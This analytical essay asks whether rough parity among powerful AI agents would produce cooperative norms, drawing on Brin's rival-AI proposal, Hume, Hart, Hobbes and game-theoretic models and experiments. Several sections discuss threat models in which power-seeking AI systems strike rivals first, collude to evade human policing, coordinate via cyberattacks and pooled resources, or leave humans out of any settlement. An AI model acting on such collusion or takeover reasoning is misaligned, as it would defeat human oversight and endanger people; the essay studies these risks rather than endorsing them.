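# Does Rough Parity Among Artificial Agents Produce Cooperative Norms?

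## The claim that equally matched AI systems would keep each other in check

Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a future with many powerful AI systems would be safer than one with a single powerful system. They argue that if no system is much stronger than the others, each has something to lose by behaving badly, because the rest can notice and retaliate. Over time, the systems would settle into habits of restraint, as rival branches of government do under a constitution, or as states do, on some accounts, when none of them can conquer its neighbours. The argument concerns AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. It depends on *parity*, which here means rough equality between agents in some stated respect. The opposite is *preponderance*, in which one agent is much stronger than the others.

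The idea is appealing because it seems to require less than other plans for safe AI. Those plans depend on giving a system good values or keeping control of one that may come to outwit its controllers, and engineers cannot yet do either reliably. A balance among rivals, if it works at all, would work even when the agents have selfish or unknown goals.

### Brin's proposal

The most insistent advocate of this claim is David Brin, an American physicist and science-fiction novelist. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) complained that almost everyone pictures AI in one of three forms: the slave of a corporation, a formless thing that spreads everywhere, or a single machine ruler like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. He expects disaster from all three and prefers a fourth, in which AI systems are separate individuals, each accountable for its own conduct. Such individuals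 can be rivals, which gives them a reason to watch one another.

In *The futility of hiding* (2024), Brin argues that rival AI systems can restrain a very intelligent system better than rules can. On this view, if programmers build ethical laws into the system, it will act like a lawyer and look for loopholes, and human regulators will be too slow to close them. Only "other lawyers who are able to keep up" can restrain it. Brin credits this approach to Adam Smith and the framers of the US constitution, who wanted to spread power more evenly and make the powerful compete.

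In the 2023 post Brin named three incentives that somebody would have to supply. The most powerful systems need a reason to become and stay separate, since systems controlled by one company or politburo would not be rivals. They also need a reward for exposing each other's faults, and Brin suggests memory, processor space or access to real-world resources. Finally, a system that has grown large while behaving well should be rewarded with offspring, by splitting into smaller systems of a size that keeps the competition fair. But giving processor space as a reward makes the best informer bigger, which reduces the parity that the scheme needs. Splitting would restore it, though Brin admits that this part "could be tricky".

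Brin expects rivalry to produce more than deterrence. Brin wrote in *Ah, the Unabomber* that if AI systems stay sceptical of one another, "ethics might emerge organically", as they did among people during the Enlightenment. In an older post, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Mind Children*, Brin hoped that ordinary humans would one day look up and see "a great diversity of mega minds, contending with each other, politely". The Foresight post traces the general idea further back, to the roboticist Hans Moravec's book of the same name.

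The evidence for this claim is historical. Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, listed markets, democracy, science, courts and sports as the arenas in which open competition cancels errors and rewards good work. A prosecutor has every reason to look for flaws in a defence lawyer's case, and a physicist gains by refuting a colleague's result. But all five have referees. A court, for example, has a judge backed by police whom neither lawyer could defeat.

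When a reader wrote in 2023 that competitive games need rules and referees, Brin agreed "at all levels". In the 2026 post Brin went further, writing that every competitive system without regulations quickly fails, that the successes of the last two centuries are "inherently unstable", and that a very light supervising mind might have to oversee the competing ones. In an interview for Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), Brin called for a unique digital licence for every agent, which presupposes an office that can refuse one. So Brin's considered view is that parity produces good conduct only when combined with enforced rules. This leaves open who will enforce rules on systems that outclass every human institution.

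Another worry is that people can cite markets and courts as examples because those arrangements lasted. Most new firms fail, and the brown tree snake wiped out most of Guam's forest birds after it reached the island. Guam was also a system of many competing agents, but people don't cite it as a model of balance. Anyone who looks only at the surviving systems will overestimate how often competition settles down.

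### Hume, Hart and Hobbes on equality

The idea that justice depends on equality of power long predates AI. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures who live among people but are too weak in body and mind ever to "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He held that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could hold no property against us. For Hume, justice is a set of conventions that people keep because doing so is useful to everyone concerned, and creatures who cannot resist give the stronger side no such reason to keep them. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see the Indians this way, and had thrown off justice and even humanity in dealing with them.

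Applying Hume's case of the weak creatures to advanced AI requires asking who the weak creatures are. The philosopher Simon Goldstein offers a modern counterpart to that case in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He uses models in which two sides weigh what they would lose by fighting against the terms of a peace, and remarks that such models don't apply to humans who step on ant-hills. As the gap in power grows, the stronger side loses less from conflict, until it has no losses to weigh against those terms.

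In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart listed "approximate equality" among the plain facts about human beings that explain why every society has rules against violence and theft. People differ in strength and intelligence, but nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest alone for long. "Even the strongest must sleep at times," Hart wrote. Everyone therefore benefits from a system of mutual forbearance. Rough equality also makes punishment possible, because those who keep the rules can together overpower the few who do not. Hart noted that states, by contrast, are very unequal in strength, and that international law has never had sanctions like those of a criminal court.

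Humans are approximately equal in Hart's sense because their bodies make them similarly vulnerable. An AI system does not sleep, may have backup copies in several countries, and can grow by acquiring more computers. AI systems would be approximately equal in this sense only if someone arranged it or some feature of the technology brought it about.

Thomas Hobbes, like Hart, started from rough equality, but he concluded that it leads to conflict rather than forbearance. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that people are nearly equal because the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or in league with others. He inferred that equals have equal hopes of getting what they want, that they therefore become enemies when they want the same thing, and that each does well to strike first. He thought only a sovereign with overwhelming power could end this. The same disagreement about what equals will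 do recurs in most of the modern evidence.

### The prisoner's dilemma and other basic concepts

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes the disagreement precise. Its standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In a version with two AI systems, A and B, each can hold back or attack. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

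| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 5 by attacking. If B attacks, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by attacking. A does better by attacking in either case, so attacking is A's *dominant* strategy, and the same is true for B. So both attack and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. Mutual attack is an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either agent would gain by switching to attack. Game theorists call holding back "cooperation" and attacking "defection". They call any situation with two or more agents a *social dilemma* if each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

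The two systems in the table are exactly equal, yet they still fight. Parity therefore does not resolve a dilemma that the agents face only once. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and AI systems will probably be in this position under present law, where each side's dominant strategy is to permanently disempower or destroy the other, even if it suffers heavy losses in doing so. They propose changing the game by giving AI systems some of the private-law rights that corporations have, such as the rights to make contracts and hold property.

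Repetition also changes the game. Suppose A and B play repeatedly. If A attacks today, it earns 5 points instead of the 3 it would get by holding back. But if B responds by attacking in every later round, A gets at best 1 point in each of those rounds, where it could have had 3. How strongly this threat deters A depends on the *continuation probability* δ, the chance that another round follows, and on other conditions from the theory of repeated games.

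Under parity, each side can hurt the other enough to make conflict worse than peace. Suppose instead that A is so strong that B's attacks barely hurt, and A gets 4 rather than 1 when both attack. A then prefers open conflict (4) to mutual restraint (3). B has no effective threat, however often they meet, and the situation is no longer a social dilemma. B is in the position of Hume's weak creatures.

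An equilibrium is defined by payoffs and strategies, whereas a *norm* is a pattern of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another and maintain, often by sanctioning breaches. Two systems that hold back because each has a weapon aimed at the other are in equilibrium, but they have no norm until they come to expect restraint as proper behaviour and object when a third system breaks it. A *third party* is anyone who is affected by a bargain but has no part in it, and the table does not show the effects on third parties. Two shops that keep their prices high are cooperating in the game theorist's sense, but their customers pay more. Economists call this *collusion* and have studied whether pricing software does it too.

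### Parity of what, and the four links in the claim

Proponents seldom say in what respect the AI systems would be equal, although it matters. Systems have parity of capability if they can solve equally hard problems, and parity of resources if they command similar amounts of computing power, money and equipment. Two copies of one model are equal in capability but not in resources if one runs on a single machine and the other on a hundred thousand. Systems have parity of the power to retaliate if each can do the other unacceptable harm after being attacked. This does not require the other kinds of parity, since a small state with nuclear-armed submarines can retaliate against a much richer one. Two systems with equal skill and hardware may still lack the power to retaliate, because whichever strikes first could destroy the other.

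Hume and Hart were concerned with the power to retaliate, Brin's scheme mostly equalises resources through splitting, and the scores that AI companies publish measure capability. Evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

The claim that parity yields cooperative norms also runs together several steps, and researchers can test them separately:

1. Parity restrains attack. Agents that could harm each other about equally refrain from doing so, and do not race to strike first.
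2. Restraint becomes a norm. The agents come to expect it of one another and to sanction breaches, including breaches that do not harm them directly.
3. The norm lasts. It survives the arrival of new agents, changes in strength and opportunities to cheat unobserved.
4. The norm protects humans, who may not be the equals of the agents that keep it.

Someone might accept the first three steps and reject the last, as several critics roughly do. Doubts about each step also add up. A reader who thinks each step is 80 percent likely, given that the earlier ones hold, should think the whole claim is about 41 percent likely (0.8⁴).

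### Equals can divide up the weak

Even if AI systems of equal strength restrained one another, deterrence would give them no reason to extend that restraint to anyone who could not hit back. Critics of the claim point to the European colonial powers. Britain, France and Germany were close rivals in the nineteenth century, but they partitioned Africa with very little fighting among themselves. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, they and other powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler had a seat. Britain and France fought together against China in the Second Opium War, and in 1900 eight powers sent troops to put down the Boxer uprising. The Europeans' rivalry, and the laws they kept among themselves, usually gave little protection to rulers who relied on them. AI systems might likewise compete fiercely and still leave humans out of any settlement they reach.

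The analogy is good, but the historical record is less uniform than critics suggest. Siam stayed independent partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer to a shared border. Ethiopia defeated Italy in 1896 with the help of rifles from Italy's competitors. Rivalry among strong powers gave some weaker parties room to manoeuvre when they had something to offer or could put up a fight. The analogy does not settle the main question, which is whether humans would resemble Siam or the Congo.

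The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a more systematic reply. They suppose that each new AI system of the highest power has a ten percent chance of sharing human values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a friendly ruler. If many systems survive, about ten percent of them will be on humanity's side, and humans can also bargain for a place in coalitions, as small states do. On balance, they judge many systems safer than one, but they concede that humanity could become a "civilian casualty" if the systems fought each other for a long time.

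The argument depends heavily on the friendly ten percent behaving like independent draws. It rests on the law of large numbers, by which the share of heads settles near one half when many separate coins are tossed. AI systems whose makers use similar data and training methods are more like copies of one coin. If the methods fail, they may fail in all the systems at once, leaving no friendly tenth. The argument also assumes that the friendly minority has influence in proportion to its numbers, which minorities often lack.

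A different reply appeals to the benefits of trade. Michael Anissimov, a writer on AI, had objected to Brin that an AI system need not care about an invitation to join human society, because the feelings that make people care evolved over millions of years of social life. The Foresight Institute post accepts this but argues that gratitude doesn't matter, because the advantages of belonging to civilisation are so great that AI systems "will have no other rational choice". That may be right while humans produce things that AI systems want. But a commenter in the online discussion of *AI rights for human safety* expects that within ten to thirty years machines will do every task better and more cheaply than any human who must earn a living by it, and concludes that competition "will not be kind to the weak". If so, AI systems would still have reason to belong to a civilisation, but that civilisation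 might not include humans.

### AI systems may coordinate more cheaply than people

Checks and balances work partly because conspiracies are hard to organise. People who plot together must find each other, agree on terms, keep the secret and trust their partners. AI systems might do all of this more easily. Goldstein suggests they could use online polls to combine preferences, digital banking and cryptocurrencies to pool resources without the help of a human government, and cyberattacks to punish members who break ranks. Goldstein imagines a gradual path that begins with strikes at companies that use AI workers and moves through shared research and mutual protection to something like taxation. In the discussion of *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, a sceptic raises the possibility that AI systems could merge and copy themselves, which humans cannot do, and doubts that competition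 among such agents would favour friendship or democracy. Copying matters for present systems too, because ten thousand agents that run on the same model cannot safely be assumed to act as rivals.

Brin acknowledges part of the difficulty in the 2026 post, writing that AI systems will find it easy to divide into separate units but harder to keep those units sincerely in competition. The publicity page for Brin's 2026 book *AiLIEN MINDS* says that AI systems "collude and manipulate for advantage" once they can act for themselves. Brin uses this point against people who want to teach AI good values, but it is at least as strong an objection to having AI systems police each other.

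Brin's answer to collusion is to reward informers, which is somewhat persuasive. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, the police separate two suspects and offer each a lighter sentence for testifying against the other. The suspects cooperate by staying silent, and the public is better off when that cooperation fails. A large enough reward for exposing a rival could break up a conspiracy of AI systems in the same way.

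Put like this, however, Brin's plan requires AI systems to cooperate in keeping the peace but defect on one another by reporting faults. Repeated dealings between equals make peace easier to keep, but they also make silence easier to keep, because a system that informs on its rivals today can expect them to inform on it tomorrow. Brin would need rewards that encourage systems to keep the peace without also encouraging them to keep silent, and humans would need to be able to tell a true report from a false one that rivals have agreed on. But AI systems that coordinate easily would also find it easier to avoid wars with each other, so humans would be less likely to be killed in those wars.

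### The polarity problem

Parity might also be temporary. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein distinguish a *unipolar* outcome, in which a single AI system shapes the future, from a *multipolar* one, in which several do. They call the problem of estimating the probability of a unipolar outcome the *polarity problem*. They assume AI systems that seek power, plan strategically and can improve themselves. The first such system has a motive to disable every potential rival before any of them can interfere with its plans. Later systems have a motive to prepare defences, so which system wins depends on timing.

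The simplest version of their model has four durations. Takeoff time (TT) is how long a system needs, from its beginnings, to become able to attack or defend. Attack time (AT) and defence time (DT) are how long it then needs to plan and carry out either. Lag time (LT) is how far the second system trails the first. The first system can strike at TT + AT. The second is safe from LT + TT + DT onwards. TT appears on both sides and drops out, so the outcome is unipolar exactly when

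AT < LT + DT.

The speed of takeoff does not matter in this version, but the lag does. If the lag is 15 days, the attack time 30 and the defence time 3, the defence is ready on day 18 of the contest and the attack on day 30, so both systems survive. If these times are averages with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days, the probability of a single winner is about 0.003. With a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, that probability is close to 1.

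When two systems are equally matched, the lag is zero and the condition becomes AT < DT, which can still hold. If attacking is quicker than defending and one system attacks, there will be one winner, even if both have identical abilities and started on the same day. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this is likely enough to worry about, since in computer security an attacker needs to find one hole that the defender has missed, while a defender needs to find nearly all of them. They note that the advantage may pass to the defence when both sides invest heavily. Equal capabilities do not by themselves give two systems equal power to retaliate.

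In later versions of the model, the systems decide whether to attack by comparing the expected value of attacking with that of leaving the rival alone. For illustration, if victory is worth 100 to the attacker, peace 60 and a failed attack 50, attacking is the better choice whenever the chance of success exceeds 20 percent. If the rival can retaliate so severely that a failed attack is worth 0, the chance must exceed 60 percent. The paper concludes that one should almost always expect an attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. Having more systems also favours defence, because an attacker must defeat them all. So does uncertainty about who is ahead, because a system that may be trailing has to fear that another will strike it first. The model therefore supports having many systems, not merely more than one, provided that they are closely matched and able to punish a failed attack.

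Peace between equals can break down when their relative strength changes. Goldstein points out that AI capabilities may grow in jumps, which makes bargains hard to trust, since the side that expects to be stronger next year will want new terms then. Brin's remedy is to split any system that grows too large, but this requires someone able to force an unwilling system to split. Brin also describes hierarchies of power as "easy attractor states", which societies fall into unless they work to stay out of them. This is close to conceding that parity decays unless it is maintained.

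### How close the leading systems are at the end of 2026

The leading AI models are close together by the usual measures, but the gap varies from month to month. In October 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that put four companies within five points of one another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 55. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. By 4 December, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026), Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points on the firm's index. If the index did not change in between, Kimi's near-parity with the leaders lasted about six weeks.

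Other analysts measure the gap in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with closed ones that only their makers can run. He measured how many days after a closed model an open one reached the same score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

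All these figures measure only the capability of models already on the market. They don't measure how much hardware each company could give its systems in a conflict, or what one system could do to another. Today's models also aren't the self-directed, power-seeking agents of the polarity problem. Still, the lag gives an idea of scale. If the second system in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model were 93 days behind the first, it would survive only if an attack took more than 93 days longer to prepare than a defence.

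## Repeated games and evolutionary models: what equality does for reciprocity

If systems A and B in the prisoner's dilemma expect to meet again, each can punish the other for attacking. Game theorists call cooperation that rests on this threat *direct reciprocity*. The best-known reciprocal strategy is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, and much of the optimism about cooperation among selfish agents goes back to that result. In those tournaments, however, every program could hurt every other program equally.

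The payoffs of A and B determine how likely another round must be for the threat of retaliation to deter A. If B plays *Grim*, the harshest reciprocal strategy, B holds back until A attacks once, then attacks forever. When each round is followed by another with probability δ, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so always holding back is worth 3/(1 − δ) to A, and always attacking is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. If B plays tit-for-tat instead, δ must be at least two-thirds, because the punishment is milder and A can do well by attacking every second round.

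Now suppose that B is weaker, so that A earns x rather than 1 when both attack. Against Grim, A holds back only if

δ ≥ 2/(5 − x).

With x = 2 the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and at x = 3 it reaches 1. So reciprocity needs each side to have enough *leverage* over the other, meaning the ability to make the other's future worse by ending cooperation.

### The condition for cooperation among unequal players

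Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, worked out how much inequality reciprocity can stand. They used a public goods game with n players. In each round player i receives an endowment e_i, such as an income, and decides what fraction x_i of it to contribute to a common pool. The contribution grows by a factor r_i, the player's productivity, and all n players share the pool equally. Player i's payoff for the round is

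u_i = (1/n) Σ_j r_j e_j x_j + (1 − x_i) e_i.

The first term is i's share of the pool and the second is what i kept. Every r_i lies between 1 and n, so a contributed token yields more than one token for the group but returns less than one to the contributor. This makes the game a social dilemma.

Suppose everyone contributes everything, and player i considers stopping for good. Player i would save e_i in each round but lose the share of the pool that this contribution used to produce, r_i e_i/n. The net saving is (1 − r_i/n) e_i per round, starting now. The others then stop contributing too, which costs i the share that came from them, (1/n) Σ r_j e_j over all players j other than i. That loss also recurs every round, but it starts one round later and so counts for only δ times as much. Player i has no reason to stop if

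(δ/n) Σ_{j≠i} r_j e_j ≥ (1 − r_i/n) e_i.

The left side measures the other players' leverage over i, and the right side measures i's temptation to defect. Full cooperation is possible only if the inequality holds for every player who has an endowment. Hauser and colleagues proved that this limit applies to all strategies, not just Grim, because the worst the other players can do to a defector is withhold everything forever.

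With two players who both have a productivity of 1.6, the condition reduces to δ ≥ 0.25 × (e_i/e_j), where i is the richer player. Equal endowments require a δ of only 0.25, while a 70/30 split requires about 0.58. At 80/20 the threshold is 1, so cooperation is impossible for any δ below that. The richer player would put in 80 tokens and get back half of a pool of 160, which is also 80. Since the richer player gains nothing from mutual cooperation, the poorer player can't encourage it by threatening to withdraw. In Nautilus' *How Inequality Imperils Cooperation* (2020), Hilbe said that if one of two players owns 99 percent, the rich player has "zero incentive to cooperate with me".

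In any game of this type, full cooperation is impossible once one player holds more than a certain share of the total endowment. If players differ only in their endowments, and payoffs rise in proportion to contributions, an equal division permits full cooperation whenever any division does. This is probably the best theoretical support for the view that parity favours cooperation.

The model is less informative about agents that can destroy each other. Its players retaliate only by withholding help, and they receive a new endowment every round regardless of what happened before. A poor agent with a devastating weapon would have leverage that the formula leaves out. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of rival AI systems, by contrast, a successful first strike removes the victim, so it can't retaliate in a later round. The condition fits better with AI systems that trade, share computing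 power or pool research than with AI systems at war.

### When equal endowments make cooperation harder

The case for equality changes once players differ in productivity. Let player 1 have a productivity of 1.9 and player 2 one of 1.3. Player 1 gives up only 5 cents for each dollar contributed, because 95 cents come back from the pool, whereas player 2 gives up 35 cents. The condition now yields two requirements:

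δ ≥ 0.077 × (e_1/e_2) for player 1, and δ ≥ 0.368 × (e_2/e_1) for player 2.

With equal endowments, player 2 is the one more tempted to defect, and cooperation needs a δ of about 0.37. Moving some of the endowment to player 1 leaves player 2 with less to withhold and gives player 1 more to threaten with. The threshold is lowest when the two requirements are equally strict, which happens at

e_1/e_2 = √[r_2(2 − r_2) / (r_1(2 − r_1))] ≈ 2.19.

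Player 1 then holds about 69 percent of the total, and a δ of about 0.17 is enough. So if agents are unequal in one respect, making them equal in another can weaken cooperation.

This matters for Brin's proposal to split AI systems that grow too large, since splitting equalises resources among systems that may contribute with very different efficiency. But equal shares do only modest harm here, and a wrong guess about who is more productive could do much more. If a regulator gave the 69 percent to the less productive player by mistake, the threshold would rise to about 0.81, and at 75 percent no δ would be high enough. Hauser and colleagues warn that the right degree of inequality is hard to find when nobody knows the productivities exactly. Productivity in the model also has a narrow meaning, which Hilbe described to Nautilus as how effectively someone's contributions produce a common good.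 An investment banker's earnings don't measure that. An AI system's score on a coding test wouldn't measure it either.

One of the paper's three-player examples includes a player with no leverage. The productivities are 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1, and δ is 0.3. Cooperation fails under equal endowments because players 2 and 3 would both defect. It becomes possible if player 1 receives four-fifths of the total, player 2 one-fifth and player 3 nothing. Player 3 can't punish anyone and contributes nothing, but still collects a third of the pool. If δ is 0.5, both divisions can sustain cooperation, and every player earns more under the unequal one (0.87 of the total endowment against 0.61). Player 3 resembles Hume's weak creatures, except that the rules of the game guarantee player 3 an equal share of the pool. If the other two could exclude player 3, their reciprocity would give them no reason not to.

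### Mistakes make equality more important

Grim is useful for finding the limits of cooperation but a poor strategy to follow, because a single mistaken defection ends cooperation for good. Two players of tit-for-tat fare somewhat better, but after one mistake they take turns retaliating. A more robust strategy is *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats the last move if it earned a high payoff and changes it otherwise. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means cooperating after any round in which both players made the same move and defecting otherwise. If both players use this strategy and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again.

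Hauser and colleagues ran simulations to test whether players who start out defecting would come to cooperate. The players remember only the previous round and occasionally do the opposite of what they intended. At each step, one player compares its payoff with what a randomly chosen alternative strategy would have earned, and the better the alternative, the likelier the player is to switch. Players usually moved from defection to strategies like tit-for-tat, and soon after to win-stay, lose-shift. When players were equally productive, cooperation was most frequent with equal endowments. With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, total payoffs peaked when the more productive player had the larger share of the endowment, close to the 69 percent that the formula gives. When one player held nearly everything, cooperation did not evolve.

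However, win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection for only one round, so it deters defection less than Grim does. In the game with productivities of 1.6, the minimum δ for cooperation between equal players rises from 0.25 under Grim to 0.33 under win-stay, lose-shift. No δ is high enough once the richer player holds more than two-thirds of the total, whereas Grim can sustain cooperation at any share below four-fifths if δ is high enough. Players who make mistakes and rely on win-stay, lose-shift therefore need to be more nearly equal than players who never err.

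It also matters whether players move simultaneously or take turns. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) studies players who take turns, which is probably closer to how AI agents would deal with one another. Each player then responds to a slightly different history, and win-stay, lose-shift no longer sustains cooperation when players make mistakes. Among strategies that remember only each player's latest move, those that still can must randomise after both players defect, cooperating again with a probability that depends on the payoffs and the error rate. None of these strategies is *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that a population using one can always drift towards other strategies that do equally well at first but later let defectors in. Cooperation still evolved in the simulations, but it tended to be shorter-lived.

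### The experiment with five kinds of pairs

Hauser and colleagues also tested the model on 436 people recruited online and matched in pairs. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which every round had a 50 percent chance of being the last. Both players knew each other's endowment and productivity, and 203 pairs finished. In the table, the two threshold columns follow from the conditions for Grim and for win-stay, lose-shift. Contributions are a percentage of the pair's endowment, and the surplus is the percentage by which the pair's joint payoff exceeded that endowment.

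| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest δ, Grim | Lowest δ, win-stay, lose-shift | Contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50, 50 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 72.2 | 43.3 |
| Unequal endowments | 75, 25 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.75 | none | 49.0 | 29.4 |
| Unequal productivities | 50, 50 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 72.8 | 43.8 |
| Aligned inequality | 75, 25 | 1.9, 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 73.5 | 55.1 |
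| Misaligned inequality | 25, 75 | 1.9, 1.3 | none | none | 45.5 | 23.1 |

People contributed nearly three-quarters of their endowment in the three treatments where win-stay, lose-shift can sustain full cooperation, and less than half in the other two. Under aligned inequality, where the more productive player was also the richer, contributions were as high as under full equality and the surplus was larger.

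Cooperation shrank in the misaligned pairs but did not vanish. The poorer, more productive player matched or exceeded the other's relative contribution from the previous round 86 percent of the time. The richer player did so 45 percent of the time, and often matched the number of tokens instead. In about one round in eight, both gave exactly 25 tokens, which was everything the poorer player had and a third of what the richer one had. Full cooperation is impossible in this treatment, but giving 25 tokens each is an equilibrium for any δ above about 0.37, and it leaves each player 15 tokens better off than no cooperation.

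These pairs also had to agree on what counts as doing one's part, a problem that equals don't have. When costs and benefits are the same for both players, tit-for-tat leads to equal payoffs, which are also proportional shares. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) proves that equal payoffs and proportional shares become different standards once costs and benefits differ, and that a strategy can hold the other player to either one. Equality may therefore help norms form by making it obvious what each player should expect of the other.

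Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, repeated the five treatments with 550 participants in Beijing and found much the same pattern. Contributions were around 70 percent in the same three treatments and fell to about 55 percent under misaligned inequality. Aligned inequality again produced the largest surplus. They then changed the game so that the pool paid a fixed reward if joint contributions reached a threshold and nothing otherwise. In this version, unequal endowments reduced the surplus whether or not they matched productivities. Groups of four showed the same reversal.

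Unequal pairs did worse in the threshold game because there are many ways to reach a threshold. Two equal players can each give half, but a rich and a poor player may disagree about whether to give equal amounts or equal proportions, and many of the unequal pairs contributed too much or too little in the early rounds. *Compromise or Alternation?*, an experiment on a different coordination problem, also found that pairs coordinated least often when their payoffs were most unequal, and that average earnings fell as inequality rose. The exception for aligned inequality thus seems to depend on returns that grow steadily with each contribution. An agreement among AI developers or AI systems that works only if enough of them join would be more like the threshold game, where equal resources did better.

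### The folk theorem: equality permits cooperation but does not select it

Meeting the leverage condition shows only that cooperation is one possible equilibrium. According to the *folk theorem*, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than they could secure on their own. A and B can each secure 1 by always attacking. Mutual restraint, at 3 each, is therefore an equilibrium if δ is high enough. So is an unequal arrangement, even though the two systems are equally strong. For example, B could always hold back while A attacks in every second round, which gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. B accepts this because refusing would bring only 1.

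Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single game, and it remains an equilibrium of the repeated game for every value of δ. Wang and colleagues found that full defection is an equilibrium of the linear public goods game even where full cooperation is an equilibrium too. Defection is also stable among the agents in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), which learn by trial and error. In that model, permanent defection is stable at every rate of exploration, while unconditional cooperation never is.

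*Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games* (Hübner, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem for players of unequal productivity. If δ is high enough, they can sustain any constant contributions that leave nobody worse off than contributing nothing. If one player is more productive than all the rest, contributions that vary from round to round can get a higher return from the same resources. Patient players can therefore sustain cooperation despite considerable inequality, but not when the inequality is so extreme that the stronger side has nothing to gain.

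Evolutionary models suggest that whether equals cooperate or defect depends on features of the population that have little to do with parity. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated populations whose members all faced the same payoffs and tended to copy whoever earned more. Some members also occasionally tried a random new strategy (mutation). In populations of 100, payoffs stayed low in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In populations of 1,000 with strong selection and a cost of cooperating close to its benefit, the outcome depended on the mutation rate. The population cooperated nearly all the time when between 0.5 and 5 percent of players tried a new strategy in each generation, but spent more time defecting than cooperating when fewer than one in 10,000 did.

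Mutation helps cooperation in two ways. First, a population of defectors starts to cooperate only when a few players of strategies like tit-for-tat appear together, which takes a long time when mutation is rare. Second, cooperative populations usually collapse because their members become too lenient and defectors can exploit them. In a large population, a steady supply of different strategies slows this drift toward leniency. Too much mutation, however, overwhelms selection and prevents cooperation.

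The players were equals in every run, so their equality can't explain why some populations cooperated and others didn't. The comparison with AI is loose, because nothing in the AI market corresponds exactly to a mutation rate. But thousands of agents that run on four or five models may not vary much, and in Nowak's simulations a large population without variety was not enough to produce cooperation.

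### Extortion between equals

A player can also use reciprocity to exploit an equal. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described *zero-determinant* strategies, which let one player fix a relation between the two players' long-run payoffs whatever the other does. Some of these strategies are extortionate, making cooperation the other player's best reply while giving the larger share of the gains to the player who uses them.

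Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, give the general formula, and a simple case shows how it works. Suppose cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 3, so that mutual cooperation earns 2 each and mutual defection 0. After any round in which B cooperated, A cooperates with probability 0.6. After any round in which B defected, A defects. If B cooperates in a fraction q of all rounds, A cooperates in a fraction 0.6q. In the long run their average payoffs are

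B: 3 × 0.6q − q = 0.8q, and A: 3q − 0.6q = 2.4q.

A always earns three times as much as B. Since B's payoff rises with q, B does best to cooperate every time, which earns B 0.8 points per round and A 2.4. A gets this advantage only by committing to a strategy first and leaving B to adapt, since A has no more power than B in this example.

That advantage is fragile. If B refuses to cooperate, B loses 0.8 points per round but A loses 2.4. B can also adopt the same strategy, in which case each cooperates only 60 percent as often as the other, so cooperation dies out and both earn nothing. Extortion does badly in large populations for the same reason, as Murase and Baek note. Where most players are extortioners, they mostly meet each other and earn 0. A newcomer who always cooperates earns 0.8 from each of them, so players who copy higher earners start to cooperate and extortioners become less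 common. The argument weakens if one side has more power or cannot adapt.

Cooperative strategies also have less of an advantage in small groups. If players copy whoever earns more, a strategy spreads by earning more than others in the group, and an extortioner with a single victim always does. Murase and Baek distinguish *partner* strategies, which aim at full mutual cooperation, from *rival* strategies, which never let the opponent earn more. Partner strategies resist replacement in large populations, while rival strategies resist it in small ones. A contest among a handful of leading AI systems looks more like a small population, at least if the many copies of each system act together.

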